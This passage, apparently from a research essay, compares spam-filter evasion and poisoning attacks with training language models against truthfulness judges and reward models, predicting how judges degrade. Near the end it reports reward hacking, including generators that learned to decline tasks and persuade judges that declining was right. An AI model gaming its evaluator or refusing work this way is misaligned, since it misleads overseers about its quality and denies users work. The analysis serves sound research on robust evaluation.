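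Graham argued in 2002 that spammers could not guess the most innocent words because those words are personal, being the names of a user's friends and the vocabulary of the user's job. That defence requires a separate filter for each user. Lowd and Meek had too few labelled messages per user for that, so they trained one filter for everybody. Wittel and Wu noted that an organisation with a single shared filter is an easier target. Training against a truthfulness judge resembles attacking a shared filter in that one judge usually scores every answer in the run. Whatever fools it on one question may therefore also work on the next.

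### Retraining on attacked mail

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. A spammer can evade a filter that looks for lists of unrelated words by hiding the words in plausible sentences. If the filter gives random wrong answers to confuse an attacker, the attacker can repeat each query and average the results.

To test it, they split their 10,000 test messages in half. In one half, they disguised each spam message by adding words from a list of 1,000 that the active attack had found, stopping as soon as the message passed the filter. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message unchanged. They added this half to the training data with the correct labels. Because 5,000 new messages would have had little influence beside the original 500,000, they also tried including up to 100 copies of each. Finally, they attacked the spam in the other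 half the same way.

Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam that the filters blocked by between 62.5% (naive Bayes under the quick attack) and 99.9% (maximum entropy under the slower one). After retraining, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had originally blocked of undisguised spam, with differences of no more than 1.4%. They also did as well as before on undisguised spam. The retraining results may be slightly too favorable, because Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies based on performance on the test data.

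Lowd and Meek's retraining results are strong evidence that a filter can learn to resist a known list of words. But the attacker never queried the retrained filters to find a new list. Those filters still added up weights, so an attacker could in principle run the same kind of search again. Lowd and Meek did not measure how many words or queries a second search would take. They "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. In the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, spammers who added words kept coming back, and neither side won permanently.

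Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained text message filters on disguised spam and then tested them on kinds of disguise left out of the training. Resistance carried over almost completely to similar disguises. It was much weaker against disguises that worked differently, such as replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one, which the filter receives as a different character. Retraining therefore seems to protect better against variations on a familiar disguise than against a new kind.

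If a developer corrects the judge once while the generator is still learning, the next training step already pushes the generator toward answers that score well with the corrected judge. Lowd and Meek tested a corrected spam filter, but not against an attacker who had adapted to the correction. Their correction also required true labels for the disguised messages, and such labels are much easier to get for spam than for factual claims.

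### Poisoning the training data

Retraining creates another way to attack the filter. If the operator trains it on incoming mail, anyone who sends mail can influence what it learns.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes. They wanted it to block so much legitimate mail that users would turn it off, letting all the spam through. Their attack messages contained a huge number of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on these messages as spam, it treated those words as signs of spam wherever they appeared.

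A small number of messages can do this because most words are rare. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" occurred in 50 of the legitimate ones and none of the spam. The filter then treats the word as strong evidence of legitimate mail. If an attacker gets 100 messages containing "invoice" into the spam training data, the word occurs in about 2% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as evidence of spam. The same messages can do this to tens of thousands of words at once.

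When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The messages used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. The attack was conspicuous because, when its messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words that the message would probably include. Guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the target messages.

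One of the two defences tested measures how much each new message harms the filter's accuracy on a small sample of known mail, and rejects the message if the harm is large. It caught every bulk attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. However, it could not detect the targeted attack, which affects a future message that is not in the sample. The other defence recalculates the filter's thresholds from the data after each round of training. It stopped the filter from calling legitimate mail spam, but almost all real spam then went into the "unsure" category.

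Graham-Cumming tested poisoning with the opposite aim, to make spam look more innocent. The filter automatically trained on every message, using its own classification as the label. Graham-Cumming sent it messages that each contained a single made-up word. These filled the spam pile with words that never recurred, which made every real spam word proportionally rarer. The share of spam caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, but this took 341,700 extra messages and let through only about 100 of 3,417 real spam messages. Deleting rare words from the filter's records would have prevented the drop.

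In the attack by Nelson and colleagues, the attack messages were correctly labeled as spam, but the filter learned to treat all their words as signs of spam, not just the words that made them spam. A truthfulness judge could go wrong in the same way without anyone intending it. If a generator learns to attach citations to false claims and the developer retrains the judge on those answers, the judge may learn to treat citations as a sign of falsehood, even in true answers. To prevent this, the developer would need to include true answers with citations in the retraining data as well.

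### Filters that give no credit for good words

Good-word attacks work because innocent words have negative weights. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) required every weight to be zero or higher. Whenever a training update makes a weight negative, the program resets it to zero. Adding a word to a message therefore cannot lower its spam score.

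One experiment compared ordinary logistic regression filters with filters that had no negative weights, using two public collections of email from 2006 and 2007. It assumed that the attacker could see every weight. Adding the 7 most innocent words got every spam message in the 2006 collection past the ordinary filters, and 4 words were enough in the 2007 collection. Adding words never worked against the filters with no negative weights.

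The protection made the filters less accurate on ordinary mail. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 one. In the 2006 collection, the share of spam caught dropped from 99.3% to 82.0%. The ordinary filter relied partly on a message's innocent words. A message containing "free" and the name of a colleague is probably legitimate, but a filter that ignores the name must classify the message using only "free".

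Fleshman and colleagues thought this was worthwhile in some settings because the ordinary filters caught nothing under attack. They acknowledged that a spammer could still remove or rewrite suspicious words, but thought doing so would take more work than appending a list of words.

In their tests on malicious software, 0.6% of the altered files evaded a neural network without negative weights, which should have been immune to added material. The network read files up to a fixed length and filled any unused space with a padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data tended to be short, so the network had learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malice. The defence depended on additions removing nothing from the input, but lengthening a file replaced some of the padding and lowered the score.

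A truthfulness judge could use the same principle by deducting points for each false claim and giving no points for true ones. Padding an answer with trivial true claims would then not raise its score. But the generator could still avoid deductions by saying less or being vague, just as a spammer can avoid suspicious words. Saying less weakens the spammer's sales pitch, but it doesn't lower the generator's reward unless another part of that reward favors informative answers.

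### Neural filters

Most of the email filters discussed so far score each word separately and ignore word order. Newer filters use neural networks that process words in context, so they might still detect spam that includes a list of irrelevant words.

Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested this on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models they had trained further to detect spam. They found words that fooled a simpler filter and added the same words to the spam they gave the language models, rather than searching for words that fooled the language models directly. They used 11 words for a collection of email from the energy company Enron, including "kaminski" and "enrononline", and 23 for mail from a linguistics mailing list, including "phonetic" and "workshop". These are the kind of words Graham had in mind,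 since they are typical of one group's legitimate mail and rare elsewhere.

When the words came at the start of a message, both models missed all the spam in both collections. The models missed between 27% and 47% of the spam when the words came after the first sentence, and between 1% and 10% when they came at the end. Without added words, the models missed between 0% and 11%. Turning the words into sentences made the attack slightly more effective overall.

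Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to early words dominating the context in which the model reads the rest. But their models read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, which may be a simpler explanation. Words added at the end of a longer message fell past that limit. Unusual names break into several tokens each, so words added at the start probably used up most of the limit and pushed the spam past it. If so, the 100% figure mostly reflects the filter not reading the spam, much as the added material displaced the padding in the malware test. A truthfulness judge that reads only part of a long answer would have a similar weakness.

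The models also did badly with no attacker involved. GPT-2 missed only about 1% of Enron spam when Tang and Li trained it on Enron mail, but 27% to 32% when they trained it on the linguistics list. They call this a simulation of data poisoning, although it is classifier decay caused by a change in the source of the mail between training and testing.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) compared six neural filters that were 97% to 99% accurate on unaltered Enron mail. The attacks chose which words to alter using one filter's scores for how strongly each word indicated spam. Replacing those words with a meaningless symbol reduced that filter's accuracy to 55%, barely better than guessing. It had the same effect on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, but another filter was still 89% accurate. Inserting random letters into the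 words reduced DistilBERT's accuracy to 64%. Replacing words with synonyms lowered no filter's accuracy by more than about 3.5 points.

The changes that hurt the filters most also did the most damage to the message. A spammer who scrambles the words "free holiday" may get the message delivered but lose the sale. Replacing words with synonyms preserves the meaning, but many of the chosen words had no synonyms, so this attack changed little of the text. Synonyms got most of the spam through in the earlier experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, but there the spammer knew the filter's weights. Some of the effects may be larger than a spammer could achieve, because Hotoğlu and colleagues altered legitimate mail as well as spam.

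The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. Five of the six filters classified fewer than half of these emails correctly, and the sixth, DistilBERT, classified 71% correctly. The spam examples printed in the study offer half-price sales and free holidays in the Maldives, and a human reader would have little trouble recognizing them. The filters had learned from one company's mail from around the turn of the century, and the AI-written emails, both spam and legitimate, probably differed too much from it. The test therefore measures how the filters handle unfamiliar material more than how they handle deliberate evasion.

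Some neural filters resist simple tricks. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a DistilBERT filter usually still classified messages as spam with high confidence after small word substitutions, spacing changes and the addition of a short harmless phrase. The paper cautions that this does not show such filters are robust in general, since stronger attacks might have succeeded. None of these tests let an attacker query the filter thousands of times, as Lowd and Meek had.

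Commercial filters can be fragile too. Salman and colleagues sent text messages from a new phone number to phones running three filtering apps. The best of the three caught 89.6% of the unaltered spam. It caught 47.3% when the researchers inserted a space into suspicious words, and 41.2% when they swapped letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. Recipients could still read the altered messages.

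Salman and colleagues defended against disguised spam by combining several filters that split text into tokens in different ways, because a disguise that fools one such filter often fails against another. This is a practical version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's advice to combine checks that take different tricks to fool. The combination worked best against disguised spam when a single vote was enough to flag a message, but this rule also blocked more legitimate messages, since one filter's mistake was enough to block them. A developer who combined truthfulness judges in this way would sometimes penalise the generator for telling the truth.

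## The field record of email spam

Lowd and Meek could only hope that operators would retrain their filters faster than spammers found new words. In practice, operators and spammers have been in that race since statistical filters spread in 2002 and 2003. Several people archived old spam, so researchers can replay parts of the race.

Graham's plan was to filter spam by its content. Spammers could get around any other barrier, Graham argued, but they had to deliver their message, so software that recognized the message would stop them. Graham expected them to respond, and compared earlier antispam techniques to pesticides that breed resistant insects. But a statistical filter would keep learning, so once spammers began to misspell a word, the misspelling would become even stronger evidence of spam than the original.

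### The first tricks

In August 2002, Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000. The next January, *Plan for Spam, Version 2* reported that a revised filter missed 2.5 per 1,000, although spam had become harder to catch since the summer. It was posted on the news site Slashdot by bugbear (2003), apparently Graham's own username. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that by August spammers were writing messages specifically to beat such filters, and that the filter still missed fewer than 3 per 1,000. All three figures were reported by the filter's designer and are based on one person's mail.

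Spammers were padding their messages with random dictionary words or with passages from books and news articles. Neither did much to Graham's filter, because most of the added words were neutral or unknown to it. Disguising suspicious words made things worse for the spammer. "Viagra" indicated spam with probability 0.9848 and "V1agra" with probability 0.9998. As word weights, these are 4.2 and 8.5, so the disguise doubled the evidence against the message. (The gap was unusually wide because Graham corresponded about spam and often received legitimate mail that mentioned Viagra.)

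Graham thought spammers were likely to succeed only by rewriting their pitches in less suspicious language. But that took a lot of work, and a milder pitch would sell less. The software spammers bought could insert random words but not rewrite a sales pitch: "It would take AI to do that." Some spammers instead cut their messages to a friendly line and a link, and these messages made up most of the spam the filter missed. Graham saw this as a retreat, since every extra click loses customers.

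Spammers were also putting more work into each message. Geoff Hulten and colleagues at Microsoft compared two samples of Hotmail spam from about a year apart. According to conference notes published by Apache (2004), the average number of evasive tricks per message rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004, and the share of spam padded with links to respectable websites rose from zero to 10%. The note-taker interpreted the links as an attack on shared lists of websites that spammers advertise. If so, this was a good-word attack that used links instead of words.

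### Which tricks died out

In 2003, spammers replaced ordinary letters with their numeric HTML codes in 5% of spam at Hotmail. Email programs display these codes as normal letters. Legitimate mail hardly ever encodes ordinary letters this way, so Microsoft could easily detect the trick, and it had disappeared by 2004. Spammers also broke up words with invisible HTML tags. They could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and the share of spam with words broken up this way rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

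Larger surveys used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with several hundred hand-written tests. Each test looks for one feature of spam and adds points to the message's score, and by default a message that reaches 5 points counts as spam. Researchers can run the tests on an archive to see how common each feature was each month. Pu and Webb did this in 2006, and Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* repeated the work on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007.

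| Fate of the feature | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
| Persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Fluctuated or mixed | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

The agreement on the first row is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb did not publish their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which also counted a feature as extinct if it had hardly ever occurred in their mail.

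Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, also examined how the filter changed. They ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million messages that trap addresses had collected between 1998 and 2010. This let them compare how common a feature was before and after the first release that tested for it. Most features became rarer, but some became several times more common.

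| What the test looks for | Year of first release | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending machine's name looks like a temporary address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending machine's name is a string of numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

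The features that vanished were mostly ones a spammer could change by fixing the sending software or the wording. Of the ten most persistent features that Guerra and colleagues list, five concern the name that a sending machine gives when it connects to the recipient's server. These names often belong to home computers, and by then spammers were sending much of their mail through infected home computers. Making thousands of hijacked computers look like a company's mail server is much harder than rewording a subject line, which would explain why these signs became more common even after filters began to look for them.

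### How fast fixed filters decayed

The new tests in each SpamAssassin release matched the most spam around the time of that release and less and less afterwards, except for those in the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge. Guerra and colleagues found that the January 2007 release was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Guerra and colleagues also sorted the spam into four groups by which releases caught it. The last row below combines the four groups by size.

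| Group of spam | Share of archive | 2002 release | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Most common kind from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Whole archive | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

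These rates are lower than users would have seen, because Guerra and colleagues turned off every test that needed outside information, such as lists of known spammers, but kept the 5-point threshold. The differences between releases are more informative. A user who kept the 2004 release would have had almost no protection, from these tests alone, against the kind of spam that was then becoming dominant. The 2009 release caught nearly all of that spam but none of the oldest group. At each update, SpamAssassin's developers had dropped between 122 and 347 tests that no longer seemed useful. Guerra and colleagues saw a slight return of the oldest group in the last years of the archive and suggested combining old filters with new ones.

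Learned filters lost accuracy faster. At Hotmail, filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old. Some new techniques worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Spammers could easily open Hotmail accounts and send themselves test messages until one passed the filter. Some also watched those accounts during a mailing and changed tactics as they went.

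Even so, spam was not clearly getting harder to filter. When researchers tested old and new learning filters on old and new mail, filters trained on spam from the same period as the test mail did about as well on later spam as on earlier spam. Filters with out-of-date training data did badly. This fits the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, in which spammers kept returning to old tricks without winning permanently.

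### Drift and deliberate adaptation

Some of this decay would have happened even if spammers hadn't known that filters existed. Fawcett's 2003 paper *"In vivo" spam filtering* distinguishes spammers' responses to filters from changes that happen because products and scams go in and out of fashion. In April 2003, for example, spammers advertised playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted", and within months the words specific to that campaign had lost most of their value as evidence of spam. Other changes are seasonal, such as the surge in the word "christmas" late in the year.

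The share of mail that is spam also changes over time. In one user's mail, it ranged from 32% to 90% of a day's messages within a single month. The first term of the naive Bayes formula, which reflects how common spam is, would then vary between −0.8 and 2.2. That 3-point range is as large as the weight of "shortest", one of the words in Graham's example that most strongly indicate legitimate mail.

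In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) sorted 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 into ten topics. Business news was the leading topic until 2004. After that the leading topic changed more often. Software, adult products, medical products and others each led for a time, and the last to lead was messages about the recipient's account. Wang and colleagues thought new topics both attracted readers and made spam harder to filter, so one can't tell from a message's topic why the spammer chose it.

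The only plausible reason for some changes in spam is to get past filters. Words broken up with invisible tags, padding that the reader never sees and links to irrelevant websites do nothing for a customer. The timing of a change is weaker evidence that filters caused it. HTML disguises rose in 2003 and began to decline at the end of that year, and Guerra and colleagues agree with Pu and Webb that detection caused the decline. But SpamAssassin did not test for them until June 2004. Other filters may have caught them earlier, or spammers may have been abandoning them for other reasons.

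A selection effect also exaggerates the decay. Developers write a test when a trick is popular, and a trick at the height of its popularity is likely to decline whatever the filter does. Guerra and colleagues mention Terry Sullivan's earlier analysis of 2,500 messages. Sullivan found that features that stayed constant over time accounted for 70% of the variation and features that changed for only 16%, and he concluded that spam evolves slowly. Nobody has measured how much of the decay of real filters came from deliberate evasion.

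Deliberate evasion may be more effective than it appears in the archives. Almost half of the spam in 2010 was still of a kind that SpamAssassin had been catching nearly perfectly since 2007. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used old software or did not know the newer tricks. Sending a message costs almost nothing, so a spammer can stay careless for years. A generator in training has no equivalent of these spammers, because each update applies to the whole model.

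Truthfulness judges can also lose accuracy through ordinary drift. A judge that learned from short answers about famous people may do badly on long answers about medicine, even if the generator was never trained on the judge's scores. To isolate the effect of optimization, a developer would have to compare the judge's errors on answers to the same questions from two generators, only one of which was trained against the judge.

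### What kept inboxes usable

Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, but only a small fraction of it reached people's inboxes, partly because people kept labeling new mail to train the filters. Microsoft trained Hotmail's first learned filter on mail that 20 people had labeled, and did not update it for many months. This worked while spammers had little reason to adapt. Later, more than 100,000 volunteers a day each labeled a message from their own mail, and Microsoft could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. The messages were chosen at random, so the labels could reveal mistakes that nobody would otherwise have noticed or reported.

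A second defense was sender reputation. Every message arrives from a numerical internet address, and a filter can record how much spam each address has sent. Spammers responded by buying enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages in the hour or so before these records were updated. Others rented infected computers, at one point for as little as $3 per machine per month. Internet providers then had a reason to find infected customers, since one spammer could get a provider's whole range of addresses blocked. Notes published by Apache describe a method, presented by Richard Clayton in 2004, that searched a provider's own logs for customers whose outgoing mail often failed to arrive, as happens when someone mails a list full of dead addresses. At first the method found about 40 infected customers a day without reading any messages.

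A sender's reputation is of little use if spammers can pose as that sender, and email originally let any sender claim any address. Three standards now counter this. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sending server add a cryptographic signature that anyone can check against a key the domain publishes. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed one of these checks to match the one in the visible "From" line, and lets the domain's owner ask recipients to reject messages that fail.

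Authentication shows which domain sent a message but not whether the message is honest. When Microsoft introduced a similar system called SenderID in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did, registering new domains and authenticating them correctly. Authentication was useful because it let a bank or shop build a good reputation that a spammer could not easily steal.

Spam also has to be profitable. Graham estimated that at best 15 recipients in a million responded. If a filter blocks 99% of a spammer's mail, the spammer has to send a hundred times as many messages for each sale. Others wanted to charge for sending email. Clayton calculated that at 30 responses per million, a fee of 0.1 cents per message would cost a spammer $33 per sale, but expected people to steal the money. Infected computers would also have sent spam at their owners' expense.

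Spammers' income turned out to be more vulnerable. In 2011, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues reported that they had bought goods advertised in spam and found that a few banks processed the card payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software on offer. A merchant can replace a blocked website quickly and cheaply, but finding a new bank takes much longer.

### How much was due to reading content?

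Graham's claim that content was the spammer's weak point was only partly right, even for Graham's own filter. The filter analyzed the entire message, including the headers, and Graham wrote in 2003 that the headers alone would have been enough to catch most spam. Links mattered too, and Graham expected the contest to "come down to links" because spammers must give customers some way to respond.

Some spam cannot be recognized from its text. Word to the Wise's *Spam isn't going away* (2018) describes a polite, plainly formatted offer of software development. SpamAssassin gave it a score of −2.7, well on the innocent side. The email consultant who received it could not tell from the content either, and knew it was spam only because it was unsolicited and had come to an address the consultant would not have given out. The same text would have been legitimate if the recipient had asked for it.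 A false claim can also be impossible to recognize from its text, since "born in 1962" and "born in 1964" are equally well written.

No study in this record switched off each defense in turn, so we don't know how much of the success came from reading content. Reading content clearly mattered early on, when filters like Graham's caught over 99% of spam and pushed spammers towards shorter and duller pitches. Other defenses also depend on it, because an address gets a bad reputation only after someone has read its mail and recognized it as spam. But judgments based on the text went out of date within weeks and had to be renewed constantly. Evidence about where mail came from lasted longer, because changing an internet provider, a block of addresses or a network of infected computers costs a spammer much more than changing words.

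### Filters in 2026

Commercial filters now catch nearly all spam in public tests. Răileanu and Luca's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (September 2026) reports that the testing organization Virus Bulletin gave awards to nine of the ten full commercial products in its public test. One of them, from Bitdefender, caught 99.994% of the spam and blocked no legitimate mail. It missed 6 spam messages in 100,000, compared with up to 500 for Graham's filter in 2002. Bitdefender's product missed 30 in 100,000 phishing messages, which try to steal passwords or money, about five times its miss rate for spam.

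Users may see worse results than these tests report. Vendors could have their products tested privately, and they did so for half of the products, whose results remain unpublished. Much of the test spam also came from trap addresses, which attract mass mailings more than targeted fraud. The rates don't show how well the products judge text alone, because the products also use the sender's identity and reputation, the links and other evidence.

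The messages that filters struggled with looked ordinary. In August 2026, a German demand for payment of an overdue invoice got past many filters. It had no attachment, it came through Amazon's email service from a domain with a valid DKIM signature, and its link led to a page that checked the visitor's browser before revealing the final destination. Răileanu and Luca had already observed in their *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review June 2026* that attackers were increasingly disguising threats as normal business.

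Spammers have also returned to padding messages with innocent text. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million phishing messages since April 2026 that promised gift cards and expiring reward points. Each message also contained hidden stories or project notes, with words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book". This is the good-word attack of 2003 with better-written padding. It can affect filters that use language models because these models often process a message's source code with no indication of which parts are visible. The hidden text may then change how the model judges the message's purpose.

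Barracuda, which sells email filters, detected the million messages itself and does not report how often the padding fooled any filter. The messages show that spammers consider padding worthwhile, not how well it works. Hiding text can also make a message easier to identify as spam. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which covers more than a year of mail from March 2024, reports that hidden content is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail. A filter that compares the source code with what the reader sees can therefore count hidden content as evidence of spam. Graham-Cumming's *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004) already noted that many spammers were using style sheets, the formatting code used to hide text in the 2026 campaign.

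Graham thought rewriting would take AI, and it is now practical. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that criminals can buy kits that use language models to rewrite a blocked message until it passes. Checks on the sender and the links have limits too. The Hacker News (2026), in *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells*, relays an example from Proofpoint, another vendor. One fraudster wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company from different, real mailboxes, asking about a different property each time. In one exchange, the link passed the reputation check because it went to a genuine google.com address, which then redirected the agent to an unrelated website.

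### Five predictions for truthfulness judges

If training a generator against a truthfulness judge resembles sending spam through a filter, five things should happen.

1. **A fixed judge loses accuracy as it is optimized against.** If the judge stays the same while training continues, it should pass a growing share of the generator's false answers. Every SpamAssassin release old enough to judge became less effective after its release, although drift and the selection of popular tricks explain part of the decline.

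2. **Padding with approved material comes before a change in substance.** The generator should first add things the judge likes, such as citations, cautious phrases or trivial true claims, while its main claims stay as accurate or inaccurate as before. Spammers padded and disguised their messages for years before rewriting became cheap. This prediction is less certain than the first, because a spammer has a pitch to preserve and a generator may not.

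3. **More feedback makes evasion cheaper.** A generator that receives a score for every answer it produces should find the judge's weaknesses sooner than one that learns from a fixed set of verdicts. Queries greatly reduced the number of words that Lowd and Meek's attackers needed, and spammers with test accounts at Hotmail adapted within a week.

4. **Retraining on fresh examples restores much of the loss.** A judge that learns from the generator's latest answers, with correct labels, should recover most of its accuracy, at least until the generator adapts again. It should also keep some old examples, since the 2009 SpamAssassin release missed the oldest spam entirely. Regular retraining kept Hotmail's filters current, though correct labels are harder to get for factual claims.

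5. **Evidence from outside the text is harder to fake.** Judges that check claims against documents the generator did not write should hold up better than judges that read only the answer. In email, the sender's machine and reputation remained useful for longer than the wording did. The exception to watch for is borrowed credibility, such as a real source that does not support the claim, which would be the equivalent of a google.com link that leads somewhere else.

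## Overoptimization of reward models in experiments and released models

Unlike spammers, who try to get past a filter, developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores want good answers, and so do its users. Even so, the scores can rise while the answers get worse. Measuring when this happens is expensive because an experimenter has to know the true quality of many answers.

### A reward model in place of the truth

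In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of collecting the human judgments that reward models normally learn from by using a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It scored pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the answer with the higher score counted as the better one. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

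They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, as in GRPO, updates the language model, which best-of-n sampling leaves unchanged.

With either method, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score almost four times the sponge's but a gold score of −0.34.

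Single questions are erratic, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted the average gain in gold score, R, against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

α reflects how fast optimization improves the answers at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. Each method has its own α and β. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question. They then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well.

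### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 (invented values). The gain then peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, a divergence of d² = 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak means choosing the best of about 147 answers. If a better proxy halved β to 0.1, the gain would peak at 1.6 when d = 4, a divergence of 16. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million answers per question, so in practice best-of-n would not reach the decline.

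The peak of the reinforcement learning curve, at d = e^(α/β − 1), is even more sensitive to the quality of the proxy. If α/β rises from 3 to 3.5, the peak moves from d = 7.4 to d = 12.2, and the divergence at the peak, d², rises from 55 to 148.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, so the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies. More training data also raised the gold scores and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but going through the same data four times did not.

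The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

They also found that a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

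### Newer versions of the experiment

The missing formula for data came four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min( log M, KL )

A simplified model in which the true quality of answers is normally distributed explains both limits. The best of N random answers is about √(2 log N) standard deviations better than average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so no policy can do better than pick the best of those 2M. The other limit applies however good the data are, because a policy within a given KL divergence can gain at most √(2 KL) standard deviations.

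More data therefore adds protection very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Doubling the data justifies increasing the divergence by only about 0.7, and a larger increase risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The trend also held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. However, Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers that imitates training with a KL penalty, not training itself. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well as √(log M).

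Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained generators and found that the gold score could become misleading. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train two kinds of smaller judge. One kind gave a score immediately, while the other learned from the gold judge's reasoning to write out its own first.

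Generators trained against the immediate judges repeated the 2022 pattern, in which the judge's score rose and the gold score eventually fell. Generators trained against the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores. The researchers read the answers and found that these generators had learned a stock way of declining the task and persuading the judge that declining was right. This trick also worked on other judges. On a public benchmark judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a generator with only 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against such tricks, because generators had used them in preliminary tests.

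A rising gold score is therefore good evidence only if the gold judge does not share the weaknesses of the judge used in training. Gao and colleagues could not have detected a shared weakness, because their experiment defined the gold model's scores as correct.

Tests on a fixed set of answers gave little warning, because after training the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge than in the generators they produced. In their review of research on reward models, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded that accuracy on such tests may not match usefulness in training. Lowd and Meek had similarly found that the more accurate of their two spam filters was easier to fool.

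### Training without a separate reward model

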